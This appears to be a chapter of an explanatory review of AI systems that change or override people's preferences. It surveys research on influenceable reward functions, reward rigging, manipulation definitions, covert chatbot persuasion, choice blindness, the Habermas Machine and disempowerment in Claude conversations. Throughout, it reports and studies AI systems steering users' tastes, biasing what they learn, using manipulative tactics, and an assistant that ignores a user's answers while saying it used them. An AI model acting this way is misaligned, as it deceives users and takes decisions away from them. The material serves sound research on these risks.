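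## People whose preferences the AI can change

Even if Marta's ratings contained no errors, her assistant could still raise its score by changing what she wants. Suppose she values a quiet evening at home at 10 and an evening of scrolling through short videos at 2. The assistant can leave her to her quiet evening or show her videos. One evening of videos changes her tastes so that she values scrolling at 12 and a quiet evening at 3, until a quiet evening restores her old tastes. An evening of videos is therefore worth 2 by her original preferences but 12 by her later ones. She sees everything the assistant does, and both ratings are sincere.

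Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of such cases. The standard model of an agent making decisions, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Unlike the hidden goal in most assistance games, θ can change in response to the AI's action a:

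- next situation and state of mind: drawn from T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)
- reward: R_θ(s, a, s′)

In Marta's case, θ has two possible values. Under the first, the best plan is a quiet evening every day, and under the second it is videos every day. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no plan is best under every θ the person could reach. Even with perfect knowledge of Marta's mind, somebody would still have to decide which θ to use to score each evening.

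### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to ten evenings that begin with Marta's first preferences.

| Whose preferences count | Ten quiet evenings | Ten evenings of videos | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has each evening (real-time reward) | 100 | 110 | Steers her |
| Those she has at the end (final reward) | 100 | 120 | Steers her |
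| Those she had at the start (initial reward) | 100 | 20 | Leaves her alone |
| Those she would have had without the assistant (natural shifts) | 100 | 20 | Leaves her alone |
| Those she has each evening, but the assistant may not alter how they develop (constrained) | 100 | Forbidden | Leaves her alone |
| Those she has now, counting only tonight (myopic) | 10 | 2 | Leaves her alone |
| One set that somebody picks as correct (privileged) | 100 or 30 | 20 or 120 | Depends on the pick |
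| All sets, each of which must rate the plan at least as high as inaction (ParetoUD) | Allowed | Forbidden | Leaves her alone |

Under real-time reward, the first evening of videos lowers the total by 8 points and each later one adds 2, so steering raises the total if the plan covers at least six evenings. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have much the same objective, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a long enough planning horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

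Final reward favours steering even if there is only one evening, because it scores that evening afterwards, at 12. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles RLHF, in which judges rate a response after it may have influenced them.

Shortening the horizon over which an AI is rewarded, as in MONA, removes the reward for schemes that take a long time to work, but it can also leave long-term harm out of the objective. For example, clickbait gets clicks right away but reduces users' trust over time, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

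Initial reward is close to the approval-directed agent's rule of asking the person as they are now, and it protects Marta. But if she had started out as a scroller, the same rule would keep her scrolling and pull her back whenever she drifted towards quiet evenings. Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it, although by then he rates every step at −10. Natural shifts can fail in the same way, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. A privileged set of preferences can also fail this way if somebody picks the ambition as the correct one.

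The constrained and ParetoUD objectives guard against such outcomes by forbidding a great deal. If the videos were choir rehearsals and all the numbers stayed the same, Marta would dread the first rehearsal, rating it 2, and soon love singing, rating it 12. Many people would thank a friend who had dragged them to that first rehearsal. But every rule that protected her from the videos would also keep her out of the choir, because the two cases are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples and conclude that the formal structure alone may not show which influence is good.

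Their examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the AI knows every reward function and how it changes. They argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even then. Their reward functions also cannot directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another, a more serious omission that they acknowledge. Marta may have firm views about becoming a person who scrolls every night, and those views matter more for endorsement than her rating of any single evening.

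### An AI that picks which answer it learns

A real assistant has to learn Marta's preferences, often while acting on them, which lets it influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it does best by asking her. The child learns nothing from her answer, because it determined that answer by choosing whom to ask. Marta's assistant could do the same by waiting until after an evening of videos to ask what she enjoys.

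Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the AI's own actions cannot bias the result on average. If R is the reward function the AI ends up with, the condition is that

E[R | history so far, policy π] is the same for every policy π.

If the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, it expects an even mixture of the two careers whichever parent it asks, so the condition holds. If it knows the parents disagree, the expected result depends on which parent it asks, and the condition fails.

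When the condition fails, the AI may give up some reward to bias what it learns. Suppose it loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career the child pursues. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. An AI may also avoid learning. In one simulation, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it gave each career equal weight as long as it asked neither. It went straight for the banker's money, with an expected reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which it would have adopted had it asked, this earned −0.1, while going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

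A learning process can be unbiased on average, or "unriggable", and still let an agent manipulate its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it earns one by losing, which is much easier. The process is still unriggable, because each colour has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, whether or not the agent makes the swap. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter.

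Developers can give any learning process this property by using a counterfactual. For example, they could tell the assistant to satisfy the preferences Marta would have reported next month if nobody had switched it on. Showing her videos would then not help the assistant, because her new tastes are not evidence of what she would have said. But nobody can observe what she would have said, so the assistant has to estimate it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance and lose some of the freedom to correct mistakes that makes human feedback attractive.

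### No credit for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a similar counterfactual to score an agent's actions. They single out the "delicate" parts of the world, for which it is hard to say what would be good and easy to do harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. An assistant's suggestion can earn reward because Marta likes it, or because it changes what she will like later. A path-specific objective keeps the first kind of credit and removes the second:

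score of action a = expected reward if the AI takes a, but the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action.

If the default is to leave Marta alone, ten evenings of videos score 20 instead of 110. Developers can work out how her tastes would have developed by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule of thumb, or assuming her tastes stay as they are now. Experiments alone generally cannot reveal these effects beyond a single step, so the calculation needs a simulation or further assumptions.

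Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person stayed put, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It can therefore adapt to changes it had no incentive to cause. In the same way, if a friend gets Marta interested in videos, her assistant can start suggesting them.

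The method's weakness is that an agent may change people even when it has no incentive to. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific training slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects the agent has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier methods, including decoupled approval, depend on the same assumption without stating it, and that nobody knows how to prove that it holds.

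The choice of default also hides a value judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) asks what it would mean for a recommender to be absent. People might see posts in chronological order, use a competitor's product or use no platform at all, and some might become more polarised without the recommender. Somebody also has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate. One alternative is to ask users what they want for their own future, such as how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. That comes closer to endorsement, but a platform that profits from their time has a reason to ignore the answer.

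### The dispute over what manipulation is

A good definition of manipulation might let developers forbid the videos and permit the choir. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine four possible ingredients of a definition (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with each. A system may have an incentive to influence people and not act on it, or may manipulate them by accident without having one. Requiring intent would exclude accidents, but researchers do not agree on how to measure intent in a neural network. Covertness seems necessary, because a person who knows about an influence and accepts it has been openly persuaded. But few people understand how a recommender works, and it is unclear how much they must know before its influence stops being covert. Marta, for example, sees every video but may not notice the trend. A test of harm requires agreement about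 which changes in a person are bad.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes goes further, doubting that the line has a useful precise definition. He argues that people intuitively picture free will as an uncaused force. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. But Ahmed's wants also have causes, including his biology and his surroundings. Byrnes therefore thinks the everyday concept rests on a mistake, and he expects an AI to find the concept less coherent as the AI gets better at predicting people. He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

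Byrnes also considers several replacements. One is to compare a person's wants with what they would have been without the AI, but this would count true information as manipulation if it changed the person's mind. Another is an AI that does not care what people end up wanting. Byrnes finds this close to the intuition, but he wants AI to explain difficult new ideas, and he thinks it cannot explain them well unless it cares whether people understand. Since beliefs and wants are entangled, it would then care about their wants too. A third is to rely on human judgement, but the AI could gradually shift that judgement. He fears that an AI with a strong long-term goal would do so while regarding its influence as helpful advice.

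One reader replied that deception, at least, can be defined without a theory of free will. A deceives H if A tells H something misleading and H acts on the false belief in a way that serves A. This definition covers Bob's lie but not Marta's case, because Marta believes nothing false. Another reader pointed to clear cases of acceptable influence, such as therapy that people have agreed to. A third answered that a fair number of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. Another suggestion was to tell the AI to avoid whatever its user would call manipulation and to ask about borderline cases. The objection was that the AI could still find a form of influence that the user would accept at the time but would have rejected beforehand.

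Byrnes's argument is strongest against making "don't manipulate" the main restraint on an AI that can model people extremely well. It is a much weaker objection to studying current chatbots, because a rough definition can still identify clear cases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The experiments, run at Google DeepMind, involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. An AI judge checked conversations about public policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden persuasive goal.

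Even so, the two versions did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people about public policy. On health, the version instructed to manipulate reversed more people's opinions. Counting a chatbot's tactics therefore measures how it treats people, but does not reliably predict how much it changes them.

### How far covert persuasion moved people

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the best evidence on the size of covert influence in ordinary use, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version followed an instruction to argue against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.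 The other versions had no such instruction, but at the end some of their users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, support shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point shift has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The three-question scale gives better but still borderline evidence that the covert arguments had a small effect.

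One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect was just 0.068 standard deviations even for people who received a covert argument because of the experiment. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

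The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot presented social media favourably to some users and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

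Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent to manipulation. But training on approval might discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion. When they generated covert and open replies to the same messages, a public reward model scored the covert ones 0.41 standard deviations higher.

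These results are reassuring about a company that secretly adds a political instruction to a general chatbot, but less informative about a system that learns through training to change people. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the chatbot did not learn from its successes, unlike the simulated one that learned to target gullible users. The experiment also measured views on a policy that people rarely discuss, so the chatbot had few chances to influence them. A video feed can affect Marta's taste in videos every time she opens it, though each exposure might have only a tiny effect.

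## Feeling in control and being in control

A system can exclude a person from a decision without changing what they want, as Marta's assistant did when it threw away her answers and told her it had used them. Psychologists have studied the difference between feeling in control and being in control by varying how much influence people actually have over an outcome, then checking whether they notice or mind.

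### A say of two points

Statistical formulas usually forecast better than people do, but people tend to abandon a formula once they have seen it make a mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its forecasts a little.

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate the students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They were told that an algorithm using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Most of them then had to choose between their own forecasts and the algorithm's. Some could not change the algorithm's forecasts at all, some could move each one by up to 10 points, and some could change 10 of the 20 as much as they liked. Two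 online experiments repeated the choice, one with 1,040 people ranking US states by number of airline passengers, and the other with 816 people doing the maths task under tighter limits on changing the forecasts.

| Task | Chose the algorithm when they could change nothing | When they could change every forecast a little | When they could change 10 of 20 freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (10 points) | 73% |
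| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (5 ranks) | 77% |
| Maths scores, online | 47% | 71% (10 points), 71% (5 points), 68% (2 points) | Not tested |

Cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 points to 2 made no detectable difference. The published abstract of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not greater control.

Being able to adjust a forecast by two points gives people very little control. In the laboratory, forecasts by people who had not seen the algorithm's differed from the algorithm's by nearly 19 points on average. If the algorithm puts a student at 60, a participant who believes the answer is 80 can submit at most 62, and one who believes it is 40 must submit at least 58. A 40-point difference between their beliefs changes the submitted forecast by 4 points. Participants with a 2-point limit moved the forecasts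 by only 1.3 points on average.

Nobody tricked these participants. They had to type out the rule that applied to them, and they could always have used their own forecasts instead. People given a small say over the algorithm's forecasts used it more often and, because it was more accurate than they were, generally made smaller errors. The exception was the airline task, where people who could freely change ten forecasts did no better than people who could change none. But the benefit depends on the quality of the algorithm, and the same offer might lead people to use one that forecasts worse than they do. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a much less accurate algorithm, and say they can't be sure that people would accept one.

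In a further experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, then chose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts were more satisfied than people who had to accept them, and those who could adjust them by at most 10 points were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only the people without control became significantly less satisfied, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the algorithm's forecasts let it make every forecast unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to.

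Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from having something to do, because people without control only looked at the algorithm's forecasts while the others entered their own numbers. The researchers also inferred a desire for control from people's choices and satisfaction, without asking how much influence they felt they had. In supplementary studies, the same team replicated the satisfaction result and found the same insensitivity when they varied how many forecasts people could change. They named professional forecasters as an especially useful group to study next.

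Asking people directly about control has its own problems. Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of somebody using eight invented apps and asked them to rate statements such as "The system let the user be in control of what they did". Short explanations of the apps' recommendations raised the autonomy ratings for a navigation app, but the rise across all eight apps was only 0.08 points on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance. An explanation may help a driver decide whether to follow a route, but it does not give the driver more routes to choose from. A questionnaire like this one could therefore record more autonomy when the driver has gained only information.

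### Reasons for choices people had not made

The forecasters at least knew how little they could change. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they are given the option they rejected. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

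People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%, and in no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later said that something had been wrong. People did not detect more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. They defended the swapped face with as much confidence and detail as faces they had chosen. Some of their reasons could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others must have come from the original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

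The same effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before a second taste or smell. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

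Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet about it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured pupil size to look for reactions people had not reported, and they describe evidence that some did notice. If they are right, people know more about their own choices than the early experiments suggest. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that this matters less for a system that learns only from what people report, because someone who notices and says nothing leaves the same record as someone who never noticed.

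Wu tried the trick on the kind of work that produces preference data for RLHF. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. They missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. The swaps were hard to spot because the page did not show the other response or the labels A and B. Still, the result means that a developer could not rely on judges to confirm that a system had recorded their choices correctly. It does not mean that most stored preferences are wrong, since ordinary annotation software is not designed to swap answers.

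In a separate experiment, Wu swapped some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in existing preference data and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a change that few quality checks would catch. Swapping half the labels at random removed all information about what the judges had preferred. Using the resulting reward model to choose the best of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, according to a model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted model's own scores for the responses it chose kept rising as it had more to choose from. The judges had made real choices that had no influence on the outcome, and this could not be seen from the scores.

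### Preferences that follow the false record

A person who defends a choice they never made may come to prefer it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had chosen, and later asked them to choose between the same pairs again. People repeated their original choice in 93.3% of ordinary trials, but in only 56.6% of swapped ones. When they had not detected the swap, they repeated it in 43.8% of trials, so they picked the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

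The last figure may exaggerate the effect, since people probably detect swaps more easily when their preference is strong, so the undetected swaps would involve weaker preferences. The 56.6% figure avoids this problem because it includes every swapped trial. The change also lasted until the end of the session, when people rated the faces one at a time. On a ten-point scale, faces they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points higher than rejected ones if the faces came from ordinary trials, but only 0.2 points higher if they came from swapped trials.

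It is less clear how far this extends to firmer opinions. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered people's answers to a political survey to place them in the opposite camp. People detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and many shifted their voting intentions afterwards. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. They also found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change, which suggests some trace of the original opinion survived. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but claims this effect only "at least momentarily".

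These experiments make the heading on Marta's stock tour look more harmful. If the words "based on what you told us" convince her that she asked for a popular tour, she may start asking for popular tours. Her later requests would be sincere, but based partly on the assistant's false account of what she had asked for.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has built a system that writes statements that a group of people with different opinions can all endorse. People's influence in this system depends on how well a model predicts their approval. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

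Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft many candidate statements. A reward model then predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members rank the statements it returns, write criticisms of the winner, and then rank new statements that take their criticisms into account. A whole round takes about 15 minutes.

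Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give 32 as a typical number of candidates and the Schulze method as an example of how to combine the rankings. If one statement would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, the Schulze method selects it. Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close a street to cars, and the reward model predicts these rankings:

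| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Close it | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
| One | Close it at weekends | Close it | Leave it open |
| Two | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close it |

Only one resident puts the weekend closure first, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that one of the two residents who want the street open would rank full closure first and leaving it open last. Full closure then beats the weekend closure by three to two and wins instead. The residents' real votes can correct this mistake only if the weekend closure is among the statements the system shows them.

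This simulated election contributed most to the endorsement the statements received, according to the 2026 paper. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that no model is likely to predict preferences perfectly, and that prediction errors could subtly bias the results. For instance, language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The researchers suggest showing people the predictions about them and letting them correct any mistakes. This seems a good idea, because a resident would otherwise have no way of knowing that the system had counted them as opposing their own view.

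### Whose opinions counted

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a large bonus, but they were not professionals. Their groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

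The machine's statements won more endorsement than those of amateur mediators. Outside raters also found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but the ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

Another experiment came close to testing whether people actually influenced the statement. After 245 people had written their criticisms, Tessler and colleagues had one version of the machine revise the statement using the criticisms and another revise it without them. Groups preferred the statements that used the criticisms. This rules out effort as the only reason people liked the revised statements. It also shows that the group's criticisms made a difference, though not how much any one member contributed.

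The researchers also measured whether minorities influenced the statements. They used a language model to place every opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and then calculated a weight w for each kind of statement:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The average minority made up 29% of its group. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism gave minorities more influence over the wording than their numbers alone would have. But these weights are averages over many groups, and a position on a single scale leaves out the reasons people gave. The measure is also rough, since the positions it gave to people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions those people reported.

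People's opinions changed too. On average, the gap between the shares of a group on either side of the issue widened by about eight percentage points, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew more often (29–32% of rounds) than the minority (20–26%). Tessler and colleagues found no sign that this happened because groups had seen more statements leaning towards the majority.

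But people gave their endorsement after reading the statements, and the researchers had trained the machine to maximise it. A statement could therefore earn endorsement by representing people's opinions or by changing them. In this respect the training objective resembles the "final reward" objective that Carroll and colleagues criticise. The changes might well be healthy, since part of the point of deliberation is that people can change their minds after hearing a good argument, but the endorsement score cannot show which ones were.

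Several critics object to the machine's purpose more than to its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around the goal of consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's view that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects an idea of what deliberation is for. Participants have no vote on these choices, only on the statements. In reply to the general worry about consensus, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion.

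Other critics focus on what the participants cannot do. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process a very controlled form of deliberation because the members never talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM website, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The private format prevents a confident speaker from dominating the group, and people may feel freer to say what they think. But members learn about the group's common ground only through the machine.

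That dependence would increase with the size of the group. Tessler and colleagues note that a statement based on 1,000 opinions, some of which the model may have made up, is already hard to check, and that optimising for endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in stages. Residents could at least compare their table's statement with what they had written.

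### Agency that people only feel

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI could take away people's power over their lives while leaving them feeling in control. They draw on research into the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. According to one leading theory, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens, and a match produces the feeling. People are aware of the feeling but not of the comparison that produces it.

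The feeling is usually reliable, and it lets people distinguish moving an arm from having somebody else move it. But the comparison starts with an intention and doesn't show where that intention came from. If an assistant spends months interesting Marta in resorts and then books one when she asks, the result matches her intention, so she has every reason to feel in control. In studies of choice blindness, people failed to notice that a result didn't match an intention they had formed only seconds earlier, which suggests that the feeling can also be wrong in a simpler way.

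Mitelut and colleagues also claim that AI systems built to satisfy people's intentions will come to change those intentions, because that eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy them. They support this with conceptual arguments and small simulations in which an AI recommends actions to a learning agent. In the simulations, the AI could change the agent's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This shows that weak influences can add up under the right conditions, but not that all such systems will behave this way, and the experiment by Velez and colleagues found very little change after eight weeks of covert arguments.

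As a remedy, they want AI systems to treat preserving human agency as a separate goal, and to do more and more of the evaluation themselves. The separate goal makes sense, because satisfying a person's intentions can conflict with leaving them able to form their own. It is harder to see why people should trust the evaluation. A system that scores its own effect on people's agency would need a measure it could not satisfy just by making them feel free.

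*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies a similar idea to life's largest choices. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for deliberately making a choice that will change who you are, is hard to undo, and closes off other lives you might have had. People can also enter a new life by "converting", when something overrides their own judgement, or by "drifting", when many small steps commit them before they realise it. The illusion of opting occurs when an AI system leads someone to convert or drift while they appear to be making a meaningful choice.

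Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, offered him a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but the contract and the agent did not exist. He then printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

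The guard believed something false, so this is also a simple case of deception. Ji's other example, which is closer to the real argument, is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look like a safe career, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the student hopes to get. Nobody has lied, and the student had many other subjects to choose from. Ji worries that rankings and confident recommendations can make one future look settled before a person can find out what that future would mean to them.

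Ji accepts that parents, teachers and job markets also shape people's ambitions, but thinks AI is different because it can compress this slow and varied influence into a single quick path, especially for people who have few other advisers. That is plausible, but the argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. It also gives no clear way to tell a student who has drifted into computer science from one who took good advice.

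### What a test of actual say would measure

A test of whether a person is in control has to check that the outcome moves towards what they wanted, not just that it changes when their request changes. In the card trick, someone who points to the blonde woman receives the dark-haired one, and would have received the blonde if they had pointed to the dark-haired woman. Their choice completely determines the outcome, but in the wrong direction.

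It should also measure how much the outcome changes. When two forecasters' beliefs differed by 40 points, their forecasts could differ by at most 4 points under the 2-point limit and 20 points under the 10-point limit. People therefore had five times as much control under the 10-point limit, but their choices hardly reflected this.

Groups need a different standard, because a fair process gives each of 1,000 people very little influence. For the Habermas Machine, a tester could take a finished discussion, replace one member's opinion with its opposite and run the system again. Because the drafts vary by chance, the tester would have to run both versions many times and compare the results. Doing this for every member would show whether some people's opinions changed the group's statement more than others'. The test might show, for example, that the system gave less weight to members who wrote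 in non-standard English.

None of this would detect the illusion of opting, because the test starts from a request and takes the available options for granted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, a tester would also have to examine how the person arrived at the goal. One way is to record what people want before they use an assistant, then give some of them the assistant and others a plain list of options. Comparing how the two groups' goals change would show how much the assistant had shaped them, but not whether it had done so through good advice. Ji adds that evaluators should ask whether a system leaves people better or worse able to compare alternatives and change course later.

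Developers could use the same experiments to measure how much say people feel they have. They could randomly give half of Marta's fellow travellers an assistant that uses their answers and the other half one that ignores them, with the same heading on every itinerary. They could then ask everyone how much influence they had. If the two groups gave similar ratings, training on those ratings would not reward an assistant for using the answers.

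## Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Choice blindness experiments show that people can defend decisions they never made, but they don't measure how often an assistant takes over people's decisions in ordinary life. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

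They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. In their example of the plan to clear a forest, someone who sends an AI-drafted comment that misstates their view is disempowered, even though they could have written their own. The definition concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do. Losing a skill therefore does not count by itself, so a driver who relies on GPS is not disempowered just because they cannot navigate by the stars.

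The first two conditions closely match the requirements for endorsement. The definition also allows for deference, since a patient who follows a doctor's orders loses nothing if the orders serve what the patient cares about.

### Measuring the potential for harm

It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could disempower someone. Doctors always have this potential because they control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their illnesses, but whether a patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that position. Similarly, some of the conversations the researchers flagged may have done the user good.

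To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as most coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four factors that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Anthropic gives these rates in its own summary of the study:

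| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

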